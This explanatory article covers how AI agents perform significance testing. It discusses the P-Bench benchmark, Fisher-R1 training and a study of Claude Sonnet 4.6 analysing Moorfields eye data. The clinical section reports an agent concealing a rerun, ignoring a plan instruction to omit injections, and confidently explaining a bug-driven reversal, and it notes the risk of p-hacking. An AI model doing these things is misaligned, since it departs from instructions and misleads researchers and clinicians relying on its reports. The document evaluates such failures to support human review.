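# Reliability of AI agents in statistical analysis: cases in which people re-checked their significance calculations

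## What a significance calculation involves and where it can go wrong

A significance test is a way to judge whether a pattern in data is stronger than chance alone would readily produce. Medical researchers use these tests to decide whether patients on a new drug did better than patients on a placebo, economists to decide whether a rise in the minimum wage changed employment, and physicists to decide whether a bump in a graph is a new particle. Until recently, a person chose the test and wrote the code, and a computer did the arithmetic. AI agents can now do all of this. An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly writes and runs code, reads the output and decides what to do next, until it has an answer to report.

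An agent usually presents its answer in a fluent write-up, which looks much the same whether the statistics are right or wrong. Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-R1*, found that agents frequently reached wrong conclusions even when their code ran correctly. Researchers in medicine, biology, particle physics, finance, social science and machine learning have rechecked agents' work. They found errors at different steps of the significance calculation, which runs from choosing a test to reporting a p-value and drawing a conclusion.

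### The p-value and its threshold

The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no effect or no association. In a trial of a treatment for high blood pressure, it is the assumption that the treatment makes no difference. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. For example, treated patients might end up with blood pressure 5 mmHg lower than untreated patients, with a p-value of 0.03. This means that a useless treatment would produce a gap of 5 mmHg or more, in either direction, in about 3% of such trials.

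Researchers compare the p-value with a threshold, usually 0.05, which they should choose before they see the data. If the p-value is below the threshold, they call the result statistically significant and reject the null hypothesis. The mathematics doesn't require 0.05 in particular, and the statistician Ronald Fisher presented it as a convenient choice, as Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) note in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*. In *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association's 2016 guidance, Wasserstein and Lazar recount the statistics professor George Cobb's complaint that colleges teach 0.05 because scientists and journals use it, while scientists use it because they were taught it in college.

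A false positive is the rejection of a null hypothesis that is true. If a test's assumptions hold, a significance threshold of 0.05 produces false positives in 5% of the cases where there is no effect to find. If they don't hold, the rate can be far higher, and the p-value won't show it. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) argue in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value tests every assumption behind the calculation at once, including the assumption that nobody chose to present this result because its p-value was small. A tiny p-value may therefore mean that the treatment works, or that an assumption other than the null hypothesis is false.

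A p-value is usually reported with an effect size and a 95% confidence interval. The effect size is how big the difference is, here 5 mmHg. The confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that a test at 0.05 would not reject, and if the assumptions hold, intervals built this way contain the true effect in 95% of studies. Both matter because a p-value depends on the size of the effect and the precision of the estimate, and doesn't show them separately. In a big enough trial, a drop of 0.5 mmHg that helps no patient can have a very small p-value, while a large drop in a small trial may not be statistically significant.

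### z-scores and five sigma

p-values bunch up near zero, which makes them hard to compare. The gap between 0.5 and 0.6 and the gap between 0.1 and 0.0000000001 are both about 0.1, as Miao and colleagues point out, yet the first is hardly any change in evidence and the second is enormous. Statisticians therefore often convert a p-value to a z-score, a number of standard deviations on the normal (bell-shaped) curve:

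z(p) = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2)

Φ gives the share of the area under the standard normal curve that lies to the left of a given point, and Φ⁻¹ gives the point for a given share. For p = 0.05, the share is 1 − 0.05/2 = 0.975, and the point with 97.5% of the area to its left is z = 1.96. The formula divides p by two because a two-sided test counts extreme results in both directions, 2.5% in each tail. P-values of 0.5 and 0.6 become z-scores of 0.67 and 0.52, while 0.1 and 0.0000000001 become 1.64 and 6.47. The data need not follow a normal curve, since the formula only converts the p-value to a different scale.

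Particle physicists express the same idea in units of sigma, the symbol for a standard deviation, but they normally count only one tail because they are looking for an excess of events. Their formula is Z = Φ⁻¹(1 − p). Five sigma, their conventional threshold for a discovery, corresponds to a p-value of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 3.5 million.

Lyons (2013) explains in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* why physicists ask for five sigma. Many three- and four-sigma effects had disappeared when more data came in. Physicists also search in many places at once, and systematic errors, which come from the apparatus and modelling rather than from chance, are hard to estimate. If a team's uncertainty is mostly systematic and the team has underestimated it by a factor of two, its five-sigma result is really 2.5 sigma, and the p-value is about 20,000 times larger. Lyons nonetheless thinks a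 single threshold should not apply to every claim, and suggests three sigma for some effects that existing theory already predicts and more than eight for neutrinos that travel faster than light.

### Four places where an agent can fail

An agent can fail in computing, in choosing the test, in selecting what to report, or in interpreting the result.

Computing is the most familiar of these. A bug can badly distort the result without producing an error message. If an agent joins two tables incorrectly and every patient appears twice, the apparent sample size doubles, z grows by a factor of about 1.41 (the square root of two), and a p-value of 0.10 becomes 0.02. A language model can also write a plausible p-value into its report when no code produced one, which ordinary statistical software can't do.

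An agent can choose a test whose assumptions the data violate. Early research on the mathematical abilities of language models mostly measured whether they calculated correctly. *Are Large Language Models Good Statisticians?* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2024) introduced StatQA, a collection of 11,623 questions, to test the choice of method instead. Each model received a description of a table's columns and had to name the relevant columns and every suitable method, without running any of them. GPT-4o, then a leading model, got 64.83% right at best, and the models' most common error was naming methods whose conditions the data did not meet. Later benchmarks such as P-Bench, a set of 425 hypothesis tests with known answers, require an agent to run the test as well.

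A badly chosen test can mislead even when it is run correctly. Suppose ten clinics with 20 patients each take part in the blood pressure trial, and five of the clinics give the treatment. Treated patients end up 5 mmHg lower. Using code with no bugs, an agent runs an ordinary two-sample test on the 200 patients and gets a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimate) of 2 mmHg, so z = 5/2 = 2.5 and p = 0.012.

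But the ordinary test assumes 200 independent patients. Patients at one clinic share doctors, equipment and a neighbourhood, so their results tend to be alike. The within-clinic correlation, ρ, measures how alike: it is the share of the total variation that lies between clinics. Let it be 0.1, which sounds harmless. Nugent and Kleinman (2021), in *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, give the usual approximate correction, the design effect, by which the analyst multiplies the variance of the estimated treatment effect. With n patients per clinic:

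design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ = 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9

The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it grows by a factor of √2.9, or about 1.70, from 2 to 3.4 mmHg. The z-score falls from 2.5 to about 1.47 and the p-value rises to 0.14. The trial's 200 patients are in effect equivalent to about 69 independent ones (200 divided by 2.9). The estimate is still 5 mmHg, but its 95% confidence interval widens from (1.1, 8.9) to (−1.7, 11.7), which includes zero.

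Even the p-value of 0.14 is a bit too low, because the normal curve understates the uncertainty when there are few clusters, and this trial has only ten clinics. In their simulations, Nugent and Kleinman had better results with a t distribution, which has fatter tails, using two fewer degrees of freedom than there are clinics. Here that gives p = 0.18. If the treatment had no effect, an agent that used the ordinary test across trials of this shape would report a significant effect about 25% of the time, rather than the intended 5%.

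Selecting which result to report goes wrong when an agent runs many analyses and reports only one, even though each p-value may be correct on its own. If there is no real effect in any of N independent tests, the chance that at least one p-value falls below a threshold p is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For 20 tests at a threshold of 0.05, that is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the new threshold is 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which brings the chance of any false positive back to just under 5%. A reader can apply the correction only if the agent discloses how many tests it ran.

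Those 20 tests could all address the same question, because one question allows many specifications. A specification is a complete set of analytic choices, covering the sample, variables, model and method of computing uncertainty. Specifications on one dataset overlap, so the chance of at least one false positive is usually below 64%, though still above 5%. P-hacking is trying specifications until one is significant and then reporting it as if it were the only one tried. It is a particular risk when the user wants a significant result. It doesn't require a long search, since Wasserstein and Lazar warn that any choice of what to present severely compromises the p-value if it is based on the results and the reader doesn't know about it.

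Physicists call this problem the look-elsewhere effect and can often quantify it. When the ATLAS experiment at CERN announced the Higgs boson, it reported 5.9 sigma at the mass of the bump and 5.1 sigma after correcting for all the masses in its search range, which makes the p-value about 100 times larger. Grosso and colleagues describe an older, cruder check, a program called GAME that hid a physicist's real histogram among a hundred simulated ones with no particle in them. The first physicist to try it picked out two simulated histograms as significant and dismissed all the others, including the real one.

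An agent can misinterpret a p-value even when it has calculated it correctly. Given p = 0.14 in the clinic trial, it might write that the treatment does not lower blood pressure. The data are too limited to show whether it does, because the confidence interval extends to a reduction of 11.7 mmHg, which would be a large benefit. An agent might also read p = 0.012 as a 1.2% probability that the treatment has no effect. The p-value calculation assumes that the treatment has no effect, so its result can't be the probability of that assumption. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found such misreadings widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

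### How people check the work

A person can check an agent's analysis by reading its code, re-running it, re-analysing the data with independently made choices, or testing the claim on new data. These checks differ a good deal in which failures they can detect.

| Check | Computing | Choosing | Selecting | Interpreting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | Yes, if the reader is careful | Yes, if the reader knows how the data arose | Only if the record includes every run | Only if the reader also checks the write-up |
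| Re-running the code | Finds numbers that no code produced, but repeats bugs | No | No | No |
| Re-analysis | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, if the re-analyst draws a separate conclusion |
| New data | Often, without showing the cause | Only with a sound test | Yes | Can overturn a wrong "no effect" if the new study is larger |

Re-running an analysis takes little effort, but it detects the fewest problems. Anyone who re-runs the clinic analysis will get 0.012 again. Re-analysis would expose the error in that analysis, but it is less effective at detecting selective reporting. If an agent tried 20 outcomes and reported the one with p = 0.03, a re-analyst who tests that outcome on the same patients will find the same chance pattern. With new patients and a valid test, a result that was due purely to chance will be significant again only one time in 20, and significant in the same direction one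 time in 40.

Checks of published research by people give some idea of what to expect when no agent is involved. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers examined social and behavioural science papers. Repeating the same analysis on the same data gave at least approximately the published result for 74% of 143 papers, and for 91% of those with both data and code shared. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Tyner and colleagues report replications with independent data, which found a significant result with the original pattern for 49% of 164 papers. The measures were only weakly related, so a paper that passes one check may well fail another.

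Competent analysts with the same data and question often get different numbers, so a disagreement between an agent and a re-analyst doesn't by itself show that the agent made an error. For the SCORE project, Aczel and colleagues had at least five analysts independently re-analyse one claim from each of 100 studies (*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, 2026). Only 34% of the re-analyses gave the same effect size within a narrow tolerance, although 74% reached the same conclusion. To show that the agent was wrong, a checker has to find the choice on which the two analyses differ and show that the data rule out the agent's choice, as the correlation within clinics rules out the ordinary test.

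## P-Bench: 425 hypothesis tests with known answers

In August 2026, Miao and colleagues introduced P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks that have already been solved. Each task consists of a research question, a dataset and a short description of the study. The agent chooses a statistical test itself, runs it in the programming language R, and reports a p-value and a decision on whether to reject the null hypothesis at 0.05. A program then compares both with a hidden answer key.

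### Where the answers come from

About half the tasks (219) come from economics and public policy, mostly from field experiments whose authors put their data and code in a public archive. Another 173 come from biomedical research, largely on cancer genetics. Only 13 use the kind of medical dataset that biostatisticians teach with, and the remaining 20 use artificial data. The tables range from 29 rows to about a million.

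Miao and colleagues did much of the construction work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which picked out statistical claims from papers, matched each claim to its data, and reran the analysis on a clean machine. For economics papers it ran the original researchers' scripts, and for biology papers it rebuilt the analysis from the methods section. The p-values in the answer keys come from the logs of these runs because a paper's text can contain slips. Miao and colleagues threw out claims that didn't reproduce, and reviewers trained in statistics and biostatistics then audited every remaining task.

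A "known answer" is the result of a published analysis that someone has re-run and checked. It doesn't establish whether a treatment really works, which nobody knows for real data. One task uses a trial of telephone therapy for older people living alone in Tamil Nadu, India, to test whether the therapy reduced depression three weeks later. The data are 3,009 measurements of 1,113 people. Measurements of the same person tend to be alike, as do those of patients at the same clinic, so an ordinary test would go wrong as it did in the clinic trial. The reference analysis is a mixed-effects regression, which allows each person a separate baseline. It gives p = 0.876, so the right decision is not to reject the null hypothesis.

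Miao and colleagues class 203 tasks as easy and 222 as hard. A task is hard if its reference method needs careful setup or its data contain a planted flaw. The methods that need careful setup include Cox regression, which compares how long patients survive, and instrumental variables, which economists use when, say, some people turn down a programme they were offered. The success rates published by Miao and colleagues imply that 91 tasks have a planted flaw. These flaws include outliers, clustered observations, and unequal variances, where the outcome is more scattered in some groups than in others, which makes the ordinary standard error wrong. The tasks cover 17 kinds of test, and no kind makes up more than 19% of them, so an agent can't do well by running the same test every time.

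### A false discovery about tumours

Miao and colleagues illustrate the typical failure with a cancer task that they gave to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026. The task was to test whether the number of mutations in a tumour is associated with its purity, the share of cells in the sample that are cancerous. GPT-5.4 identified a few tumours with extreme values but still ran a linear regression, and it reported a highly significant association. The reference analysis used Spearman's correlation, a rank-based test, and found no significant association.

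An invented example shows how a few tumours can do this. Suppose nine tumours have 1 to 9 mutations and purities of 52, 44, 60, 48, 56, 64, 40, 58 and 46%, in that order. The correlation is −0.03. Adding a tenth tumour with 100 mutations and a purity of 90% raises the correlation to 0.84 in a linear regression (p = 0.002), because a point that far out pulls the line towards itself. Spearman's test replaces every number with its rank, so the tenth tumour is one place above the ninth instead of 91 mutations above it. The correlation drops to 0.25 and the p-value rises to 0.49.

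A regression can be valid even with outliers. Some tumours really do have enormous numbers of mutations, and excluding them would also be a mistake. But a claim about tumours in general shouldn't depend on a handful of them, and GPT-5.4 had already identified these as unusual. The agent's working included a warning about the outliers, so a person who read it could have caught the mistake.

### Two ways to score an answer

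P-Bench has two scores. Raw is the share of attempts in which the agent makes the right decision at 0.05. For Strict, the agent's p-value must also be close to the reference p-value after conversion to z-scores:

Strict = Raw and |z(reported) − z(reference)| < 0.5

Suppose the reference p-value is 0.001 and an agent reports 0.04. Both are below 0.05, so the agent correctly rejects the null hypothesis and passes Raw. The z-scores are 3.29 and 2.05, a difference of 1.24, so the agent fails Strict. This seems fair, because a result expected by chance once in 25 studies is much weaker evidence than one expected once in 1,000.

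Suppose the reference p-value is 0.049 and the agent reports 0.051. The evidence is practically identical, with z-scores of 1.97 and 1.95, but the p-values lie on opposite sides of 0.05. The agent therefore makes the wrong decision and fails both Raw and Strict. It would have passed both if it had reported 0.014, which is much further from the reference. Such a failure can easily happen in P-Bench. One task, on mutations of the gene ARID1A in two types of breast cancer, has a reference p-value of 0.0495, so an agent that dropped a few patients for a good reason could end up on the wrong side of 0.05.

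Raw is therefore harsh near the threshold and lenient everywhere else. Strict fixes the leniency and keeps the harshness.

### What the models scored

The table gives percentages. Figures in every column but the last are averages over three attempts at each task. The last column shows the share of hard tasks for which at least one of the three attempts had the right decision.

| Model | Easy, Raw | Easy, Strict | Hard, Raw | Hard, Strict | Hard, Raw, any of three |
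|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9 | 64.7 | 58.3 | 30.5 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9 | 54.2 | 46.8 | 26.3 | 69.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.1 | 26.3 | 37.4 | 18.2 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5 | 41.4 | 51.5 | 23.7 | 66.7 |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 33.0 | 81.1 |

GPT-5.4 did well on the easy tasks if only the decision counts. On the hard ones it made the right decision 58.3% of the time, and its p-value was also close to the reference in only about half of those cases. Fisher-R1-14B, a much smaller model that Miao and colleagues trained from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B for this kind of work, roughly matched GPT-5.4. Its lead on the hard tasks under Strict, 33.0% to 30.5%, is five or six tasks out of 222, which is too few to show that it is better. Some tasks also share a dataset, and two test almost the same thing in the same trial, so the 222 tasks provide less information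 than 222 independent ones would. Miao and colleagues don't report a significance test of the difference.

Some of the low scores probably have little to do with statistics, because an attempt counts as wrong if the scoring program can't read the agent's final answer. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, made the right decision in 48.1% of its attempts at easy tasks, where random guessing would get 50%. Bad statistics alone are unlikely to produce a score below chance, so the model presumably often failed to finish or to state its answer in the required form. DeepSeek V4 Pro may have had the same problem. It was 22 points behind GPT-5.4 on the easy tasks with one attempt, but with three attempts it solved 93.1% of them, compared with 95.6% for GPT-5.4. Miao and colleagues don't report the number of unreadable answers for GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek V4 Pro.

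The scores for three attempts are less encouraging than they look. A coin tossed three times would be right at least once 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³), which is higher than any model's score on the hard tasks. A user also has no answer key and can't tell which of three conflicting answers to believe. The scores are more useful as a measure of consistency. GPT-5.4 failed all three attempts on 32% of the hard tasks, and those tasks account for about three quarters of all its failed attempts. When it gets one of these analyses wrong, it usually gets it wrong again, so asking it to repeat the analysis is a poor way of catching the mistake.

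A coin flip may be too low a baseline, because an agent that always rejects would beat it if "reject" is the right answer for most tasks. Miao and colleagues don't report how often it is. Among the first 90 tasks in alphabetical order by type of test, "reject" is right for 62 (69%), including 31 of the 43 easy tasks and 31 of the 47 hard ones. If all the hard tasks were like those 47, an agent that always answered "reject" without opening the data would score 66% under Raw, which is better than GPT-5.4 and level with Fisher-R1-14B.

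The 90 tasks may not be representative of the full benchmark, since they cover only six of the 17 kinds of test and include none with a planted flaw. A flaw that produces false positives makes "reject" the wrong answer. Still, a Raw score of 58.3% on the hard tasks may show no statistical skill. Strict is harder to pass by guessing, but an agent that always wrote "p = 0.01, reject" would still pass it on 23 of the 90 tasks (10 of the 47 hard ones), because p-values between about 0.002 and 0.038 are all within half a unit of 0.01 on the z scale. GPT-5.4's Strict score of 30.5% on the hard tasks is therefore better than a constant guess, but possibly by only about ten points.

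### How Fisher-R1 learned to test hypotheses

Miao and colleagues started from models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Anyone can download the weights of the finished model from the page for *Fisher R1 14B* (Miao and colleagues, 2026), so a hospital could run it on its own machines without sending patient data to an outside company.

Real statistical problems with checked answers are scarce, so Miao and colleagues made artificial ones. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 draft a simulation script for each of 27 statistical methods, and corrected the scripts by hand. Each script generates a dataset, such as the response times of two servers or the lifetimes of laptop batteries, and runs the appropriate test on it to produce the answer key. They varied the sample size (from about 30 to about 4,800), the effect size and the wording of the question to produce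 8,642 tasks, including some with no effect and some with a borderline effect.

Training had two stages. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through a sample of the tasks by a fixed routine of exploring the data, checking the assumptions of the candidate test, choosing a method, running it and drawing a conclusion. It produced 4,611 worked solutions. Miao and colleagues kept the 3,851 that passed their quality checks, which required, among other things, the right decision and, where there was a p-value, one within a factor of ten of the answer key. The smaller model learned to imitate these solutions.

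The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. The model attempted each task eight times, and an attempt counted as good if it beat the average of the eight. Each attempt earned a reward:

reward = 0.9 × e^(−|Δz|) + 0.1 × (1 if the decision is right, 0 if it is wrong)

Δz is the difference between the two z-scores, and any z-score above 5 counts as 5. An attempt with no code or no readable answer gets zero reward. For the earlier pairs, the reward is 0.9 × 0.29 + 0.1 = 0.36 for reporting 0.04 when the reference is 0.001, and 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.88 for reporting 0.051 when the reference is 0.049, even though the second decision is wrong. Raw, one of the benchmark's own scores, ranks these two answers in the opposite order, but the reward's order seems right.

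Miao and colleagues gave no reward for naming the correct test because several tests may be defensible for one question, and they expected a bad choice to produce a p-value that is far off.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the Strict score on hard tasks was 13.2% before training. Imitation alone raised it to 14.3%, reinforcement learning alone to 25.2%, and the two together to 30.6%. Miao and colleagues also tried two simpler methods on the larger model, which started at 23.7%. Training it on StatQA questions about which test to use raised its score to 27.3%, and letting it look up the documentation of relevant R functions raised it to 29.1%. Fisher-R1-14B scored 33.0%. Knowing which tests exist and how to call them evidently helps, but practice with checked p-values helps more.

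### Which errors remained

Miao and colleagues reviewed one attempt by the 7-billion-parameter version at each of the 425 tasks. That version passed Strict on 212 tasks and failed on 213.

The largest group of failures, 78, came from how the agent specified the model or the study design. In 29 of these it chose the wrong kind of test, and in the rest it chose the right kind but set it up wrongly. Another 65 failures came from how it handled flawed data. No failure was purely an arithmetic error. The agent got the same p-value as the reference analysis whenever it estimated the same quantity with the same sample, model, weights and method of computing uncertainty. Re-running its code would therefore have exposed none of the 143 errors in specification and data handling.

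The untrained model had failed in a different way. It didn't finish the analysis on 185 tasks, and training cut this to 36, which accounts for much of Fisher-R1's improvement. Finishing more analyses doesn't explain all of it, since the score on tasks that call for Spearman's correlation, the test in the tumour example, rose from 7 to 42 out of 55. Training also seems to have made the model worse on some tasks. Fisher-R1 solved 118 tasks that the untrained model had failed, but the total rose by only 88, so it must have failed 30 that the untrained model had solved. Some of those failures are probably due to chance, as each model had only one attempt at each task.

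Fisher-R1-7B was still weakest on flawed data, passing Strict on 57.2% of the clean tasks and 23.1% of those with a planted flaw. Only 60 of the task variants in its training data contained missing values or outliers, so it had little training on such flaws.

### Whether a failing answer is a wrong answer

Miao and colleagues accept that several tests may be defensible, but Strict uses only one reference p-value per task. In the trial of telephone therapy, for example, the alternative hypothesis is that therapy reduces depression. An agent that takes this literally will run a one-sided test, which counts only reductions as evidence, and will report p = 0.438. The reference value, 0.876, comes from a two-sided test. Both analyses lead to the same decision, and many statisticians would accept either. But the scoring formula converts their p-values to z-scores of 0.78 and 0.16, and the difference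 of 0.62 is enough to fail Strict.

Software can produce similar gaps. Miao and colleagues had the agents work in R partly because Python's statistical libraries often have different defaults, for example in how they compute standard errors that are robust to unequal variances. An analyst who prefers Python could lose marks because of these differences.

Very small p-values are also a problem. For 18 of the 90 tasks in the count above, the reference p-value rounds to zero. Suppose the exact value is 10⁻¹⁰ and an agent reports 10⁻¹². A journal would print both as p < 0.001, but the z-scores are 6.47 and 7.13, so the agent fails Strict under the published formula. The training reward avoids this with its cap at 5, but the published definition of Strict has no cap.

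Miao and colleagues also scored the models with twice the tolerance, allowing z-scores to differ by up to 1. The one-sided therapy answer would pass under this rule. GPT-5.4's score on the hard tasks rose from 30.5% to 38.4%, and Fisher-R1-14B's from 33.0% to 42.0%. The narrow tolerance therefore explains some of the failures, but most of GPT-5.4's answers on hard tasks still had the wrong decision or a p-value far from the reference. Even an answer far from the reference can be defensible. For example, one synthetic task compares two server pools on 200 response times. The answer key uses a rank test (p = 0.018) and lists the t-test (p = 0.071) as the naive mistake. The rank test suits the task's question, which is whether the distributions differ, but the t-test would have been the natural choice if the question had been about average response time.

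Miao and colleagues didn't have statisticians attempt the P-Bench tasks without the answer key, so nobody knows whether a good statistician would score 95% under Strict or 60%. That score could be well below 100%, given how often the SCORE analysts got different numbers from the same data.

Other features of the benchmark could make the scores too high. The papers, scripts and course notes behind the answer keys are mostly public, so GPT-5.4 and its competitors may have been trained on some of them. Miao and colleagues checked that P-Bench's questions don't closely resemble the ones they trained Fisher-R1 on, but they couldn't check other companies' training data. They also discarded every analysis they failed to reproduce, and those were probably among the messier ones.

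P-Bench also doesn't test for some kinds of failure. Every task comes with one hypothesis and a threshold of 0.05, so an agent never has to correct for multiple testing and has no reason to hunt for a significant result. The agent doesn't have to judge whether an effect is big enough to matter, either. Miao and colleagues acknowledge these limits and offer P-Bench and Fisher-R1 as aids to human statistical review rather than replacements for it.

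### Newer models

OpenAI and its competitors have released stronger models since GPT-5.4, but there don't seem to be any published P-Bench scores for them. The newer models are better at statistical theory. In July 2026 Edgar Dobriban, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, used GPT-5.6 Sol Pro to disprove a decades-old assumption about the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. This widely used correction for multiple testing limits the share of false positives among the results a researcher reports as significant. Statisticians had assumed, without proof, that it also works for two-sided tests on correlated, normally distributed data. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly disproves a 30-year-old statistics conjecture in 90 minutes*, GPT-5.5 had found nothing after about 20 hours of work with several agents. In the counterexample, the share of false positives is 0.104 when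 the procedure should keep it to 0.1, so few researchers will need to change what they do.

A model that can do this surely knows that outliers distort a regression, but GPT-5.4 knew that too, judging by the tumour task, and it didn't change its choice of test. *SleuthBench*, a September 2026 benchmark of tables with hidden signals, provides evidence on newer models' practical work. Six models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, could write and run Python to find the signals. They correctly answered 83.8% of questions about what was wrong with a table, but only 41.9% of questions about how the columns affect an outcome. Claude Sonnet 5 got 18.8% of the latter right. The models also did slightly worse when a question described a business concern (62.1%) than when it used the language of data science (67.1%), which often names the diagnostic to use.

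The high score on flawed tables contrasts with P-Bench, where Fisher-R1-7B did worst on flawed data. Fisher-R1-7B is a far smaller model, which may partly explain the difference. The tasks also differ. In SleuthBench's data-quality questions, the agent is told to look for a flaw and only has to find it. P-Bench questions are about subjects such as tumours or tax collectors, so the agent has to notice the flaw unprompted and then adjust its analysis.

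## An agent working through clinical data, stage by stage

A P-Bench task starts with a question and ends with a p-value. A clinical researcher also has to think of the question, write a plan for the analysis and explain the results to other doctors. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, September 2026) reported how an agent handled the whole sequence with data from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London.

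### Five stages and 27 runs

The patients had wet macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels damage the centre of the retina, and received eye injections to treat it. Fu, Keenan and colleagues (2020), in *Insights From Survival Analyses During 12 Years of Anti-Vascular Endothelial Growth Factor*, had already analysed the records of 7,802 patients. Their data and code are public, so Wu and colleagues had reference results to compare with. The three outcomes were the time until a patient could read 70 letters on a standard eye chart, the time vision then stayed at that level, and the time until it fell to 35 letters or fewer.

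The original analysis uses two methods. Kaplan–Meier estimation gives the share of patients who have reached an outcome by each point in time, allowing for those who leave the study early. Cox regression gives a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which different patients reach the outcome. The hazard ratio for starting vision was 1.43 per five letters, so patients who started five letters better reached 70 letters at a 43% higher rate.

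Wu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 through three Anthropic products: Chat, where it can't run scripts on its own; Code, where it can; and Cowork, where it has the most freedom. In nine runs, the agent received the data and proposed research questions. In another nine, it received short descriptions of the three outcomes, wrote its own plan and carried it out. In the last nine, it received a detailed plan based on the original paper and only had to carry it out.

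Two graders with experience in eye research scored the questions from 1 to 5. A researcher with six years' experience in clinical data analysis compared the agent's plans, code and results with the originals, and the original analyst confirmed the findings. The team also checked the reported numbers against the logs line by line, and a clinician checked the write-ups against the original paper.

| Stage | Result |
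|---|---|
| Proposing questions | 9 of 9 runs produced two questions each; average scores were 3.0 for novelty, 4.2 for importance and 3.5 for feasibility |
| Writing the plan | 9 of 9 plans chose the right main methods |
| Running the analysis | 17 of 18 runs finished; 9 had the right number of patients for the first outcome and 11 had the right hazard ratio for starting vision |
| Reporting the numbers | Nearly all summaries matched the logs; one described a rerun without disclosing it |
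| Interpreting the results | 8 of 17 write-ups were fully satisfactory, 7 had minor issues and 2 had clinically important errors |

Only five of the 18 analyses had both the right number of patients and the right hazard ratio. With the detailed plan, the number of runs with the right patients rose from two to seven out of nine, but the number with the right hazard ratio fell from seven to four. With so few runs, the fall could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the detailed plan made the agent's regression models more accurate.

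### Errors that barely mattered

In seven of the nine runs where the agent wrote its own plan, it analysed 5,794 patients for the first outcome, compared with 5,978 in the original analysis. The cause in the six Chat and Code runs was a strict inequality, such as "less than" instead of "less than or equal to", which excluded everyone exactly on the boundary. A statistician would have settled the boundary cases in the plan. Leaving out these 184 patients, 3% of the total, barely changed the results. The median time to reach 70 letters was still about two years, and the hazard ratio for starting vision was still about 1.43.

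The supplied plan stated who was eligible, which mostly prevented this error. Wu and colleagues write that every finished run with that plan had the right number of patients, although their table lists 5,809 for one of these eight runs.

In five runs, the agent calculated the hazard ratio per letter of vision instead of per five letters, the usual clinical unit, and got 1.075. Over five letters this becomes 1.075⁵, or 1.44, so the result is the same. The p-value is also the same, because the estimated effect and its standard error shrink by the same factor. But a doctor who expects the usual unit could take 1.075 for a much weaker effect.

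In one Chat run, the plan treated vision as a continuous number, but the script divided it into categories and crashed. The agent then summarised a corrected rerun without mentioning the change, which a statistician would have disclosed. The rerun's concordance, the share of patient pairs that a model orders correctly, was 0.700, compared with 0.749 in the original. Unlike most of the agent's errors, this one would be obvious to anyone who re-ran the original script.

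### Errors that changed a result

The supplied plan contained an instruction to leave the number of injections out of the Cox model, and the reason for doing so. The agent put it in anyway in all eight finished runs with that plan.

The number of injections can bias the analysis because it grows with time. A patient who reaches 70 letters after three months has had only a few injections, while one who takes five years may have had dozens. A model that treats the final total as known at the start will link injections with slow recovery, regardless of their actual effect. A statistician would leave the total out, or divide each patient's follow-up into intervals and use the running count in each.

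The hazard ratio for starting vision fell to between 1.22 and 1.26 in four of the eight runs and stayed at about 1.43 in the other four. Wu and colleagues don't explain why. The agent departed from the plan, but a different plan could have included injections in some form. Fu and colleagues themselves list the number of injections as a predictor, with a hazard ratio of 1.12, so they must have fitted a model that included it.

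In one of the Chat runs, the agent made an error when it turned the supplied plan into code, and the error affected the final statement about significance. The hazard ratio for starting vision came out at 1.22 instead of 1.43. Wu and colleagues call this a bias of 15%, but because a hazard ratio of 1 means no effect, the estimated advantage of better starting vision fell by about half, from 43% to 22%. An effect of that size would almost certainly still be significant in a study this large, so checking the p-value against 0.05 would not have exposed the error.

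The result for age did change, from significant in Fu and colleagues' analysis to non-significant in the agent's. Fu and colleagues had found a hazard ratio of 0.88 for every five years of age, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.86 to 0.90. That corresponds to a z-score of about 11, which is very strong evidence that older patients are slower to reach 70 letters. The clinician graded the disagreement as a minor issue. The injection count is the likely cause, but Wu and colleagues don't report rerunning the analysis without it to check.

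A Cowork run with the same plan used Python instead of R and divided the patients' follow-up into far too many intervals, producing a table with 83,088 rows instead of the original 35,949. The model's concordance rose to 0.867, which made it look better than it was. The effect of starting vision on the second outcome was also reversed. The agent wrote that patients with better starting vision "paradoxically" kept good vision for less time, and gave doctors a confident explanation. A statistician would have treated the reversal as a reason to look for a bug, and counting the rows would have helped to find it.

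In another Cowork run, the agent followed its own plan and reported that aflibercept was significantly better than its rival at getting patients to 70 letters. The original study had found no difference on this outcome. Wu and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agent had invented the significance or read too much into a result. In a Code run, the agent made the opposite error, finding no significant drug effect on any outcome, contrary to the original paper. Any comparison of these drugs needs care because they weren't assigned at random and the choice of drug was correlated with when a patient was treated.

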